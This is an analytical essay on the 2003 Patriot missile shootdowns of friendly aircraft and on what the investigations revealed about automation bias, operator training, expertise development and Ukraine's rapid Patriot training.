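After the loss of the Tornado, commanders added a safeguard, apparently to get a second look at each track before a shot. As Hawley described it in 2017, batteries stayed in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. This created a new danger, because when a hostile track was on the screen, an order to prepare the launchers had the same result as an order to fire.

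Just after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two F/A-18s back towards the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives the main points of US Central Command's published summary of its investigation. One battery mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion's command centre, which also labelled the track a missile. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was aimed at it and the unit it was defending. Each report seemed to confirm the others. The centre then ordered the launch of two missiles, one of which killed White.

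Hawley describes the order differently. He writes that the tactical director said, "Bring your launchers to ready", and meant only to prepare for an engagement. The director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles or forgot under pressure. The first available launcher fired. Riggs's Army sources also describe an order to ready the launchers, followed by an automatic launch. They add that the operators could have pressed a switch to see whether the track was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the missiles launched before anyone could check.

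The sources also disagree about what the radars were tracking. Central Command concluded that operators had mistaken the F/A-18 for a missile. In 2017, Hawley wrote that the track was false and resulted from electromagnetic interference between radars. In his view, the Patriot missile opened its own seeker near the expected target, found no ballistic missile there and locked on to the nearby F/A-18.

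Interference between radars could reconcile the two accounts. According to Ding, when several Patriot radars stood close together and tracked the same aircraft, their pulses could create a false missile trajectory. If that happened here, the radars were tracking White's aircraft and the missile on the screens did not exist. The agreement between the two batteries would then be poor evidence of a missile, because such interference can mislead several crews at once. No one is likely to settle the question, because Riggs found that none of the battalion's data recorders had been working.

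Some crews resisted the same error. According to Riggs's sources, White's companion aircraft also appeared as a ballistic missile on the screen of Alpha Battery, about 100 miles to the south. The officers there had orders to launch, but they held fire and examined the flight data first. The next day, fifteen missiles appeared at once on the screen of the battery that had killed White. The battery had lost contact with the battalion and had authority to shoot, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did not fire.

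These accounts come from unnamed soldiers, so they should be treated with some caution. They suggest that Patriot crews could catch a false track when they had time, or when experience had taught them to expect one. Alpha Battery had time because it was further from the supposed missile's target. The other battery was distrustful because of a fatal mistake the night before.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that this effectively removed Patriot from combat, because a ballistic missile may arrive before anyone can obtain permission. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so the restriction was never tested.

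### Official findings on training

The harshest criticism of the training came from the Army's own board of inquiry. Its report is classified, but Hawley and Mares published short extracts. The board criticised crews' pre-deployment training for emphasising "rote drills" over the "exercise of high-level judgment". It considered Patriot too deadly a weapon to give to soldiers who had met only a "limited standard" of training. It also wanted the Army to reconsider how much expertise Patriot operators need.

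The board was criticising the standard itself, which is more serious than finding that two crews had failed to meet it. The British inquiry supports this reading. It described the crew that shot down the Tornado as "fully trained", but found that the training had concentrated on recognising generic threats rather than on threats specific to Iraq or on identifying false alarms. Crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and the operators in the Tornado case did all three.

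Hawley describes the culture of the Patriot force in nearly the same words. The similarity is weaker corroboration than it appears, because the American and British investigators exchanged information and the British board had access to American witness statements. Both accounts may have drawn on the same few interviews.

The Defense Science Board instead asked what kind of war Patriot suited. The system's operating procedures were largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The Board accepted that heavy missile attacks would require such a design. But in 2003 friendly sorties outnumbered Iraqi missiles by about 4,000 to one, and the training was a poor fit for those conditions.

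The Board wanted operators to have more control over engagements, which would require changes to software, displays and training. The public summary does not go into detail about the training, but Hawley quotes an unclassified extract from the full report recommending that crews practise on "confusing and complex scenarios that contain unbriefed surprises", meaning events that nobody has told them to expect. The false tracks of 2003 were surprises of this kind for most of the crews that encountered them.

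### The Patriot Vigilance project

General Vane had read the boards' conclusions and was convinced that human performance was part of the problem. In 2004 the Army Research Laboratory received his question about vigilance by email, and its human research director forwarded it to Hawley with a message of three question marks. Hawley replied that he knew what the general meant and was not surprised by the shootdowns.

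In 1992, after failing to persuade Army developers to be cautious with automatic mode, Hawley wrote an unpublished paper on the dangers of automation in air defence. A warrant officer from the Army's investigating team later told him that it had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in the 2003 war. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), the project's first technical report, is a revised version of that paper.

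Vane worried that Patriot operators showed a "lack of vigilance", a "lack of cognizance" of what their displays were showing, and an "absolute trust in automation". The first gave the project its name. He wanted to know how the air defence branch had reached the point where such incidents were almost inevitable, not another minute-by-minute reconstruction, which the boards had already done. The researchers spent the summer and autumn of 2004 reading the boards' documents, interviewing people around Fort Bliss and observing Patriot training and operations.

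Hawley sets out the explanation they gave Vane that October, which begins long before the war. Patriot's designers automated many functions without working out what operators would still have to do, whether people could do it, or how to train them. Operational tests then showed that the software sometimes misclassified tracks. Developers did not fully correct the fault, and training and operating procedures did not cover it. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991 strengthened the belief that it would not confuse an aircraft with a missile.

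The problem was worse because units trained for air battles by drilling routines and the branch tended to put inexperienced people in the battery and battalion control stations. Hawley argues that all this had created the conditions for automation bias before the fighting began in 2003. He warns against blaming the operators too much, because they had largely done what the Army had taught and rewarded.

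The project recommended that the Army re-examine its use of automation, the roles of operators and the relationships between levels of command, so that soldiers and not the software made the final decision to fire. It also recommended developing more effective missile crews and command teams, which meant reconsidering how much expertise the job required, as the Army board had asked. It is sensible to put automation and command roles first, because better operators are of limited use if the system gives them no opportunity to intervene.

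The project is a careful case study by people who knew the system well. The researchers did not compare well-trained crews with poorly trained ones, so they could not measure how much the training contributed. Hawley had held much the same view for over a decade, and the incidents fitted it closely. The best-supported part of the explanation is that the training never covered a known fault, because this rests on the Army's own test results rather than on anyone's judgement about culture.

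### Training among the other causes

None of the published findings identifies training as the sole cause of either shootdown, and most give more space to equipment. The British board named eight contributory factors in the loss of the Tornado, one of which covered both firing doctrine and training. The others were the missile classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the battery's isolation, its IFF procedures, the aircraft's faulty IFF, the routing and control of aircraft, and misleading instructions to aircrew.

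The board did not rank the factors, but its wording suggests that a working IFF would have been the surest protection, while better training would have made the shootdown less likely. It said without qualification that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement. It said that holding fire would "probably" have led the software to reclassify the aircraft, and that a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the crew "more likely" to recognise it.

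The Ministry of Defence published five of the board's twelve recommendations and three more from the commander who reviewed them. None of these eight concerns the training of Patriot crews, and several deal with the Tornado's IFF and airspace coordination. This does not mean that the board thought training unimportant, since Britain could not rewrite an American training programme and the board did ask British liaison officers to follow up what the United States did after its own report.

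Short official statements did not mention training. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, cited the failed IFF, the wide classification criteria and the weak rules of engagement when he informed Parliament. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's IFF and found no negligence by the Patriot crew. That finding concerns individual fault and does not show that the Army had prepared the crew well.

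The Defense Science Board also ranked identification equipment first among the shortfalls, citing the poor performance of Mode 4. The lack of a shared air picture came second, and Patriot's automatic way of operating, including the training to trust it, came third. The board's members were puzzled that Mode 4 had performed badly in many exercises without a lasting fix. They devoted a February 2004 meeting to IFF, while only one briefing on their published list has "training" in its title. Titles only roughly indicate what was discussed, but these are consistent with the order of the findings.

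The investigators disagreed more about the conduct of the Patriot crews in the F/A-18 shootdown. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that Central Command found violations of standard launch procedures, though the published summary did not describe them. Hawley maintains that the crews in both incidents did what they had been trained to do. He thought the tactical director did not deserve the reprimand that the Army board recommended, and according to Central Command nobody was disciplined. Without the classified reports, it is impossible to tell whether the violations were serious departures from training or small ones that had been tolerated in training.

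Ding argues most directly against training as the main explanation for the accidents. He traces them to the Pentagon's software procurement, in which contractors settle the design early and hear from operators only when it is too late to change much. He doubts that more experienced operators could have reduced the risk substantially, because the identification problems left them too little time and information to overrule the machine. In his view, training is a late attempt to compensate for a fault that better design would have prevented.

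The argument is strongest for the Tornado. An experienced crew would still have had a broad software label, no IFF reply, no Mode 1 codes and a poor link to headquarters. They might have noticed that the track did not behave like a missile and waited, but they would have risked their own lives on a suspicion.

The F/A-18 shootdown is harder to attribute to poor training. Better training would not have removed the false track, and a display that clearly warned of an imminent automatic launch might have helped as much as any course. But if Hawley's account is right, the last step depended on knowing that a launcher returned to ready in automatic mode will fire at a valid target, which training can teach. Alpha Battery's decision to check the data, if Riggs's sources are right, also suggests that operators had a useful way to intervene.

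The acquisition and training explanations partly overlap. The misclassification fault that operational tests had revealed belongs to both, because correcting it would have meant changing the software, but crews' existing training could have included a warning about it.

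## Why repeated drills may not produce judgement

The Army board's complaint about "rote drills" fits a more general argument that John Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory developed in reports between 2005 and 2007. A drill teaches a crew to give a known response to a known situation. The software already handles most known situations, so the Army needs the crew mainly for the unusual ones. Practising the usual situations does not by itself prepare people for unusual ones, and it may make them worse at handling unusual ones if they learn to expect the software to be right. A crew could therefore pass every test and still be unable to handle the unusual situations that justify having a crew.

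### Skills, rules and knowledge

Hawley's team took some of its terms from Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied how people run automated industrial plants. In *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983), Rasmussen divided human performance into three levels.

Skill-based performance is smooth, practised movement that needs no conscious control, such as riding a bicycle. Rule-based performance follows a stored procedure, such as a recipe, that a person has worked out from experience or learned from someone else. Knowledge-based performance begins when no rule fits. The person must then decide on a goal, form a plan and test it, often by reasoning from a mental model, an internal picture of how the system works.

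Patriot crews work at all three levels. A soldier who has set up a launcher many times handles the equipment largely by skill and follows the sequence of steps by rule. Following an engagement procedure is also rule-based. If the track is hostile and the weapons status permits a shot, the assistant presses the switch within the time shown. Doubting a track's label is knowledge-based, at least for an operator who has never seen a wrong label. The procedure may require the operator to check the track's identity, but it cannot list every error the software might make.

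Setting up equipment and fighting an air battle also need different tests. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) point out in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* that setup proceeds step by step, with clear rules for any branches, so an evaluator can time the work and count the errors. In an air battle, the crew chooses its next action based on what is happening, and several different sequences may work equally well. They warn that a trainee could meet the standard for each separate task and still be "clueless" about fighting the battle as a whole.

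Rasmussen also noticed that people can read the same indication in two ways. He called it a "sign" when it triggers a rule, and a "symbol" when a person uses it to reason about how the system works. For example, the crew that shot down the Tornado saw the label "anti-radiation missile" on their screen. An operator who reads that label as a sign takes it to mean "fire in self-defence". An operator who reads it as a symbol understands that the object's flight profile falls within the software's broad criteria and that the object has not answered an electronic challenge. A friendly aircraft descending with broken identification equipment also fits that description, but an operator who reads the label only as a sign has no reason to consider that possibility.

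Rasmussen's example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. One operator told Congress that he had interpreted a gauge according to the emergency procedure, which assumed the kinds of accident the designers had anticipated. Another described trying to work out which procedure applied, when none covered what was happening. Like these trained operators, Patriot crews can find themselves looking for a rule that does not exist, and they have far less time to realise it.

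### Recognising a situation

Reasoning from first principles is slow, and the Tornado crew had at most a minute to decide. Hawley's team needed an explanation of how people make good decisions that quickly, and found one in the work of the American psychologist Gary Klein.

ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* gives the example of firefighters, who matched the fire in front of them to a prototype formed from many earlier fires and so knew what to do. Klein calls this recognition-primed decision making and describes the model in a chapter of *Decision Making in Action* (1993). Military textbooks instead describe listing the options, scoring each against weighted criteria and choosing the best. Klein (2008) recounts that several researchers, working separately, found that people did not generate and compare options in this way.

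Hawley and Mares apply the model to air defence as a loop. Cues from the tactical situation let an operator recognise a pattern, which brings to mind an action that suited it before. The operator then uses a mental model of the system to imagine carrying out the action, and goes ahead if the imagined result is acceptable.

The Tornado decision shows how this might work, although nobody has published an account of what the crew was thinking. The cues were a track coming straight at the battery, no reply to the electronic challenge, and a "missile" label. An operator who had seen every such track turn out to be a missile would recognise an attack and think of firing. Imagining the result of waiting would strengthen the case for firing, because waiting would seem to mean being hit. Recent experience may also have inclined the crew to fire, as FlightGlobal reported that the battery had successfully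 engaged an Iraqi ballistic missile the day before.

An operator who had seen returning aircraft mislabelled would also know the pattern of a friendly aircraft whose identification equipment has failed. This pattern draws attention to different cues, such as whether the track is too slow for a missile, whether an air base lies ahead of it, and whether its path is changing. When the operator imagines firing, they also consider that the shot could kill a friendly crew, so a few more seconds of watching may seem worth the risk.

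An operator who has seen only normal patterns is badly placed to catch an abnormal one. They have no similar error to remember, so they would have to notice that something about the track does not fit, which requires knowing in detail what a real missile looks like on the screen. But if every missile label in training was correct, they never had to learn this, because they could always get the right answer from the label without checking the track's speed, height and course. Their idea of a missile may amount to little more than the label. A mislabelled aircraft then looks normal to them, and they will probably identify it as a missile quickly and confidently.

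### Routine expertise and the learner's permit

Hatano and Inagaki (1984) introduced the distinction between routine and adaptive expertise in *Two Courses of Expertise*, a paper about how children build up knowledge through experience. In air defence, routine expertise is competence in standard situations, where things are what they appear to be. Adaptive expertise is the ability to notice that a situation is not standard and work out what to do about it. Hawley and Mares attribute much of the difficulty to noticing. A routine expert may be able to solve the problem but carry on with the procedure because nothing has prompted them to stop.

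*Re-examining the integration of routine and adaptive expertise*, a review of research on physical skills in the health professions, disputes such a sharp division. It argues that repetitive practice is much less repetitive than it looks, and that all skilled movement involves some adaptation. This applies to much of a Patriot soldier's work. Soldiers who set up launchers on different ground each time are learning to adjust, even if the checklist never changes. The argument is less reassuring for the air battle, because a crew can repeat a battle many times with small variations and never encounter a wrong label.

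Hawley and Mares would keep drills, since adaptive training in their scheme builds on a crew's thorough knowledge of the basics. They object to stopping at drills and treating the certificate as proof of more than it tested. Experts whom the team interviewed often described certification at Table VIII, the intermediate crew test, as a "learner's permit", and Hawley and Mares agreed. They also took Table VIII to be the "limited standard" that the Army board had condemned, but outsiders cannot check this while the board's report remains classified.

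Their distinction between certified and qualified crews follows from this. A certificate records a past result, while calling a crew qualified predicts how it will perform in conditions the test may not have included. The comparison with a learner driver is, if anything, too favourable to the Army's system, because a learner has an experienced driver in the next seat, while a newly certified crew may go on duty with nobody more expert in the cabin.

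Crews may mistake skill at routines for expertise. Hawley and colleagues call this "experiosclerosis", a word they borrow from Klein and Pierce. Unit evaluations encouraged the mistake by measuring only how well crews performed the drills.

The weak point in the distinction is that there is no agreed test for being qualified. Hawley and Mares proposed judging crews on the whole job, using benchmark scenarios of known difficulty. But by 2017 Hawley was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for people who supervise a nearly autonomous weapon. A commander who must report whether a battery is ready can do little with a standard that its main advocate has trouble defining, and will probably rely on the certificate instead.

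### How a drill can teach trust

A drill also teaches a crew which habits earn a good score. The air battle score sheet from 2008 gives a rough idea of how this could work. An omitted step, such as a required identity check, lost 6 points, while a hostile missile that got through because of a crew error lost 30. Suppose that a crew is short of time and that stopping to check a label has a probability *q* of letting a missile through. If every label in the exercise is right, checking costs 30*q* points on average, and the crew gains by skipping the check when

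30*q* > 6, or *q* > 20%

If the label has a probability *p* of being wrong and the check would reveal the error, skipping the check loses 6 + 61*p* points on average, because the penalty for shooting down a friendly aircraft was 61 points. When *p* is 10%, the crew gains by skipping only if *q* is above about 40%. Crews don't do this calculation, but they could learn the same lesson from enough scored exercises. The scenario writer sets *p*, and when *p* is zero, checking only loses time.

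The UK Ministry of Defence summary of the Tornado inquiry attributes habits of this kind to Patriot training. FlightGlobal quotes a separate US Central Command finding that the crew fired "in accordance with existing procedures and rules of engagement", so they did well by the standards of a drill. FlightGlobal also calls the operators "newly trained", while the British board called them "fully trained", and both can be true of people who have just finished a syllabus.

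Adding the errors of 2003 to the drills would be useful, since the same faults may return, and a warning about false tracks might have helped the crews involved in the F/A-18 shootdown. But Hawley and colleagues cite a caution from Rasmussen's later work that what was once abnormal can become routine when crews rehearse it. A crew that practises the false missile track of April 2003 until it knows the answer has learned one more rule, which does not prepare it for a fault that has not yet occurred.

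### Brittle software and brittle crews

Hawley claims that crews trained mainly by drill are "brittle in the same sense" as Patriot's algorithms. The software is brittle because it copes badly with situations that its rules do not fit. A drilled crew also works from rules, which were written for much the same situations as the software's.

If he is right, the crew is a much weaker safeguard than it appears. Suppose, with invented figures, that the software mislabels one track in 1,000 and the crew overlooks one wrong label in ten. If the crew's errors are independent of the software's, the crew will miss a wrong label on only one track in 10,000. But if the crew has learned to look for the same features as the software, it will find the software's wrong labels convincing. It might then overlook nine in ten of them, despite seeming reliable on ordinary days, and would miss a wrong label on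 nine tracks in 10,000.

However, people are less confined to their rules than software is. If Riggs's sources are right, Alpha Battery's officers held fire on a false track in 2003. They had presumably had the same training as everyone else, though they had more time than the batteries nearer the front. Their example counts against the strong version of Hawley's claim, that drilled crews fail wherever the software fails. It is consistent with a weaker version, that drills add little to a crew's ability to catch the software's errors and that crews who can catch them learned how elsewhere.

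### Support from outside Hawley's team

Rasmussen and Klein developed their theories independently of Patriot, but Hawley and a few colleagues did most of the work of applying them to it, and their reports cite one another heavily. Official investigators support parts of the argument. The Army board criticised both the drills and the standard, the British board found that training encouraged trust in the system, and the Defense Science Board asked for exercises that include surprises. In their published findings, none of these boards compares a crew's brittleness with the software's or divides expertise into routine and adaptive.

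The best evidence from outside Hawley's laboratory is the 2017 Army Research Institute study by Graves and colleagues. They compared the Patriot training they saw with a standard ranking of thinking skills, which rises from remembering, understanding and applying to analysing, evaluating and creating. They found that the training was often intense but mostly exercised the lower three skills.

In the evaluations before deployment, staff added new and plausible situations to the simulated battles, sometimes at short notice, so the drills were not mindless repetition. But situations that called for a real decision were still rare. When a crew did badly, it fought the same battle again, or a close variation, and tended to reapply the steps it had used before. The aim was to perform the steps correctly, and crews did not necessarily learn why they were correct or how to apply the lesson elsewhere.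 Hawley's team had described a similar problem a decade earlier.

Graves and colleagues' agreement with Hawley is not fully independent, because they had read Hawley's work and used it to define the problem, so they knew what to look for. They also watched training rather than combat, and did not test whether heavily drilled crews do worse than others when a label is wrong. Their observations are good evidence about what crews practised, but much weaker evidence about how it affected their judgement.

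The researchers found that experienced Patriot soldiers rarely agreed on every aspect of the reasoning that a scenario called for, and they saw no standard set of good practices for making decisions. This also complicates Hawley's proposal that expert mentors explain to trainees why a decision was right or wrong. If the experts disagree, a trainee may learn one mentor's habits instead of sound judgement.

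### When fast, uniform action is better

Missile defence often needs what drills produce. Rasmussen wrote that acting on signs may be the normal way for people to be efficient, and he did not regard rule-based work as inferior. In *Ecological Interface Design*, Vicente and Rasmussen advise designers not to force people to think at a higher level than the task demands. A crew with seconds to stop a ballistic missile should not work out its procedure from first principles. Predictable crews are also easier to coordinate, since a battalion has to know what each of its batteries will do. Graves and colleagues note that the Army often discourages junior officers from innovating because an inexperienced officer's improvisation could lead to disaster.

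This is a good reason to drill the response to a missile but a poor reason to drill belief in the label, because the crews also believed the F/A-18 was a ballistic missile. However, a crew in a hurry cannot easily separate responding from believing the label, and a habit of pausing over labels will slow down urgent engagements.

In a mass attack, the delay could be fatal. If eight missiles arrived together, with 15 seconds left to fire at each, a crew that took 10 seconds to check a label would check the first missile in time but finish the second 5 seconds too late. By the time it had checked all eight, it would be too late to stop seven of them. Hawley's team wants operators neither to trust the system blindly nor to mistrust it entirely, but admits that even well-prepared operators may not manage this.

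Reformers who rely on the historical record could also overcorrect. Graves and colleagues observed in 2017 that recent American combat offered no example of a crew wrongly deciding to let a hostile weapon through. Investigators after 2003 had to explain why two friendly aircraft were shot down, but had no case in which a crew's hesitation left a city or base unprotected. Lessons drawn only from those cases will favour caution, whether or not it suits the next war.

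The hardest objection for any training reform is that judgement is useless without an opportunity to apply it. Hawley himself complains that automatic mode gives operators few places to influence an engagement. The screen can be as much of an obstacle as the controls, because an expert who sees only a label and a countdown has little more to work with than a beginner. Hawley and colleagues cite Klein's observation that automated filtering can hide the cues experts use to recognise a situation and can keep novices from learning them.

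Hawley moved closer to this view over time. In 2017 he wrote that reliable human supervision of a complex automated system is in many respects "an unreasonable performance expectation". He still wanted longer and better training. But training can prevent a wrong shot only if the console shows the operator some evidence against the label early enough to act on it.

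## How long it takes to make a competent operator

US Patriot soldiers must pass the basic test within 90 days of joining a unit, the intermediate test within 180 days and the advanced test within 270 days. If judgement depends on having seen many situations, as Klein's model suggests, these deadlines may allow too little time, whatever the crews practise. Hawley and colleagues argued this in 2006, using an estimate from psychology and two comparisons with other organisations.

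### The 5,000-hour estimate

Donald Norman, an American cognitive scientist, estimated in 1993 that a novice needs at least 5,000 hours of practice, or two years of full-time effort, to become an entry-level expert in any complex activity. He described three phases of learning. A learner first gathers facts, such as what each symbol on the screen means, then turns them into skill through long practice under a coach, and finally reorganises this knowledge by studying the subject in depth and comparing cases. Hawley and colleagues thought that ordinary training could cover the first two phases, but that the third depended on private study and professional education, which trainees have to want to do.

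Hawley and Mares count all relevant preparation towards the 5,000 hours, in school and in the unit. A generous estimate for an enlisted operator who takes the full 270 days, at 50 hours a week, is:

270 days ≈ 39 weeks, and 39 × 50 ≈ 1,900 hours

20-week school course: 20 × 50 = 1,000 hours

total ≈ 2,900 hours, or 58% of 5,000

A crew becomes usable earlier than this, when it passes the intermediate test. An operator who passes on day 180 has at most about 2,300 hours, and a lieutenant has fewer because only twelve weeks of the basic officer course covered air defence systems.

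Soldiers practise for far fewer hours than these totals, which count every working hour as practice. Hawley and colleagues estimated that maintenance took up more than half of the enlisted course. The unit programme also includes driving, packing up and setting up. A crew that fought four 45-minute air battles every working day for 39 weeks, about the busiest pace that Graves and colleagues observed, would fight for only 585 hours. Planning and reviewing battles should count as practice too, but even twice that figure is less than a quarter of 5,000 hours.

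Not every hour at the console counts towards Norman's figure. As Hawley and colleagues use it, the figure refers to deliberate practice, in which a learner works on particular weaknesses under an expert who corrects them. Much of the unit training they watched was closer to "free play", in which crews fought through a scenario without close supervision. They also cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's argument that automated equipment can be hard to learn on. A beginner on a manual system can start with simple situations and move on to harder ones, but an automated system may do nearly everything until the operator has to step in.

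Operators continue to learn after certification. At 50 hours a week, they could make up the missing 2,100 hours in another 42 weeks if they stayed in the job, practised all day and lost no skill. Even so, by Norman's estimate, the Army certifies operators well before they are experts.

### How Israel and US air traffic control used the time

Hawley and colleagues asked Patriot experts how soon a US soldier could qualify. The experts said an officer could qualify in about eight months, with four months of Patriot training at the school and as little as four in the unit, and an enlisted assistant in about nine. Hawley and colleagues compared these times with those for Israeli Patriot officers and for the US controllers who direct aircraft between airports. The figures date from 2006 and may not match current requirements.

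An Israeli Patriot officer needed at least 31 months, and began as an enlisted soldier:

| Stage | Minimum time | What the trainee did |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training | 4 months | Qualified as a lower-grade tactical control assistant |
| Service in a battery | 4 months, and up to a year | Observed in the control station under supervision and did other duties |
| Second assistant's course | 2 months | Qualified as a higher-grade assistant and led a squad |
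| Two officer courses | 7 months | Learned an officer's duties, if selected as one of the best sergeants |
| Service as a lower-grade tactical control officer | 12 months | Trained extensively in simulation but did not join crews on real alerts |
| Tactics course | 2 months | Qualified to serve on alert |

Less than half of the 31 months was coursework. For most of the remaining time, trainees worked in a battery without being responsible for a real engagement. All the training for the two console jobs was in air battle management, whereas the American courses also taught maintenance. Israeli crews took regular practical examinations after certification, and anyone who failed came off alert duty automatically.

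The difference is greatest among officers. An Israeli soldier could become a higher-grade assistant after ten months, only slightly longer than the American nine. But on alert, the Israeli control station had a crew of three officers, all first lieutenants or captains, while an American lieutenant might sit beside a specialist. US warrant officers, who have earlier console experience and longer schooling, are closer to the Israeli officers in preparation. The US Army already had comparably prepared people, but often used them elsewhere.

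Air traffic controllers took 28 to 40 months to train. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, tested applicants for aptitude and then taught them for four months at its academy in Oklahoma City. Much of the teaching was in simulators, with about two instructors for each student. One coached the student during the exercise and the other checked particular skills. The instructors were retired controllers.

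Trainees then spent two to three years as apprentices at the centre where they would work, depending on how complicated its airspace was. To direct traffic alone, a trainee had to meet performance standards and convince a mentor that they were ready. A controller who moved to another centre had to start the apprenticeship again, though an experienced one might finish it faster.

The FAA had also noticed that people who spent time at a centre before the academy learned faster and dropped out less often. Hawley and colleagues attribute this to the informal knowledge people pick up at work, which helps them understand what they are taught later.

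Air traffic control is an imperfect comparison, because an apprentice controller handles real aircraft on every shift, makes many decisions and soon sees the results. A Patriot trainee could spend the same two years in a battery without a single engagement. Extra months would help Patriot crews only if the Army filled them with demanding simulated battles and good coaching, as the Israelis apparently tried to do.

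Hawley and colleagues noted that both organisations trained people for more than three times as long as the US Army did, but they did not claim that either had found the right length. They asked the Army to set training time by what operators had to learn rather than by administrative convenience. That is reasonable, but the comparison does not prove that longer training produced better decisions, because nobody gave the Israeli and American crews the same difficult air battles and compared their mistakes.

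### How much practice explains

The 5,000-hour figure is less firm than a "rule", which is what Hawley and colleagues call it. They also cite researchers who put the transition from novice to expert at 10,000 hours, and they note that the number depends on what one means by an expert. If changing the definition can double the figure, the Army cannot use it to judge whether a particular operator is ready.

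Research published since then has also questioned how much practice time can predict. In a meta-analysis, a statistical combination of earlier studies, Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014), in *Deliberate practice and performance in music, games, sports, education, and professions*, examined whether people who had practised more also performed better. Macnamara and colleagues (2016), in *The relationship between deliberate practice and performance in sports*, summarise the results, which combined 157 measurements from more than 11,000 people. Deliberate practice accounted for this much of the variance in performance, a measure of how widely people's results differ:

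- 26% in games
- 21% in music
- 18% in sports
- 4% in education
- less than 1% in professions

The correlation between practice and performance (0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one) ranges from about 0.5 for games to below 0.1 for professions. The amount of practice people need also varies widely. Gobet and Campitelli found in 2007 that some chess masters had practised for little more than 3,000 hours and others for more than 23,000.

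The percentages describe differences between people, not how much of any one person's skill comes from practice, so the result for professions does not refute the 5,000-hour estimate. If every operator in a battalion had practised for exactly 3,000 hours, practice time would explain none of the differences between them, even if nobody could do the job without it. Some of the unexplained variance also comes from poor measurement, because people remember their hours badly and performance at work is hard to score. Macnamara and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but found that practice still explained much less than half of the variance under a wide range of assumptions about measurement error.

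Defenders of deliberate practice object that the meta-analysis defined it too loosely, as any structured activity meant to improve performance. The original research on musicians concerned private practice on goals that a teacher had helped to set, which is much narrower. This objection could make the theory defensible, but it does not support the Army's timetable, because if only closely coached practice counts, Patriot crews have even fewer relevant hours than calculated above.

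The research therefore weakens the case for 5,000 hours as a threshold, but not the argument that experience matters. It is also a reason to distrust any fixed period, whether 270 days or two years, since some people will be ready early and others never will be. Hawley and colleagues are somewhat inconsistent. They want trainees to advance when they reach a standard, but also write that there is "no way to avoid the 5,000 hour rule". Their first position is easier to defend, although it requires a test of whole-job competence, which the Army lacked.

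### Ten weeks at Fort Sill

The most obvious challenge to the idea that training must be long is that the US Army trained 65 Ukrainians on Patriot in ten weeks in 2023. They covered advanced scenarios that normally take 30 weeks of study, according to *US Military Offers First Glimpse of Training for Ukrainian Troops in America* (2023).

The Ukrainians were not typical recruits. Bertrand and Graef report in *Ukrainian troops impress US trainers as they rapidly get up to speed* that Ukrainian military leaders had picked every member of the group. They ranged in age from 19 to 67, many had been skilled engineers before the war, and several had more than one degree. They had also used the S-300, a Soviet-designed air defence missile system, in combat. Their battalion commander had already intercepted several Russian missiles, while the American battalion commander had never intercepted a missile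 outside training.

The ten-week course also involved more training than its length suggests. Trainees worked ten hours a day, six days a week, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of DoD Training of Ukrainian Armed Forces* (2024). That is about 600 hours in total, the same as twelve weeks at 50 hours a week.

The Army fitted four courses into this period, each of which normally takes 8 to 24 weeks. It ran them at the same time for different people, so no trainee learned everything. Instructors split the 24-week maintenance course in two, with one group studying only the radar and the other the launcher and control station. They also cut introductory lessons on the equipment from days to hours by skipping lectures and starting with the hardware.

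About 20 instructors taught the group. Carberry describes in *Ukrainians a 'Quick Study' on Patriot System; U.S. Army Taking Notes* how the trainees gradually took over part of the programme. They designed scenarios around the tactics they had seen Russia use and changed some of the crew positions. This is much closer to what Hawley's team wanted than to a rote drill, but the trainees could do it only because they already knew what a real attack looked like.

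American instructors were impressed, and one told Bertrand and Graef that the Ukrainians were the best students he or she had seen from any country. Reporters watched the group set up a battery in 45 minutes, the time limit for being ready to fire in the US intermediate test. But the Army did not let reporters interview the trainees, and drills work better for setting up than for any other part of the job.

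The DoD Office of Inspector General concluded that the Ukrainians could operate and maintain Patriot. Its auditors watched lessons, interviewed instructors and two Ukrainian officers, and reviewed the checks that American evaluators made during two further weeks in Poland. The audit gives no scores from simulated air battles. The two officers wanted more time on the real system with live fire, and the American command in Poland reported that trainees also wanted more time in Poland.

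This is consistent with the 5,000-hour estimate, because Hawley and Mares count earlier relevant experience. A trainee with 88 weeks of full-time S-300 practice, at 50 hours a week, would have reached 5,000 hours by the end of the course. It is unclear how many trainees had that much practice, and the youngest probably did not. The case shows that experienced air defenders can learn a new system quickly. A senior leader at Fort Sill suggested to Carberry that the Army might therefore train its own soldiers faster as it modernises. That could work for Patriot veterans moving to new equipment, but a new lieutenant has no such experience.

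The Ukrainians' background may have helped in another way. The same leader said that their older systems required more manual calculation, while Patriot gave more help in deciding when and how to fire. Hawley and colleagues had asked in 2006 whether operators should first learn in a less automated setting. The S-300 veterans had in effect learned that way, but their success could equally reflect careful selection, combat experience or motivation.

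### The crews' record and later training

Ukraine received its first Patriots in April 2023, and its crews have since fought far more engagements than the Americans did in 2003. A Ukrainian commander says one unit has destroyed nearly 250 targets, more than 140 of them ballistic missiles (Khomenko and Frolova, *Just one American Patriot system has already taken down 140 Russian ballistic*). The American general Christopher Cavoli had doubted that Ukraine would master the system quickly. He now considers Ukraine's use of it a success and says US forces are learning from it, according to RBC-Ukraine's *'Success story': US general says Americans now learning Patriot use from Ukraine* (2026).

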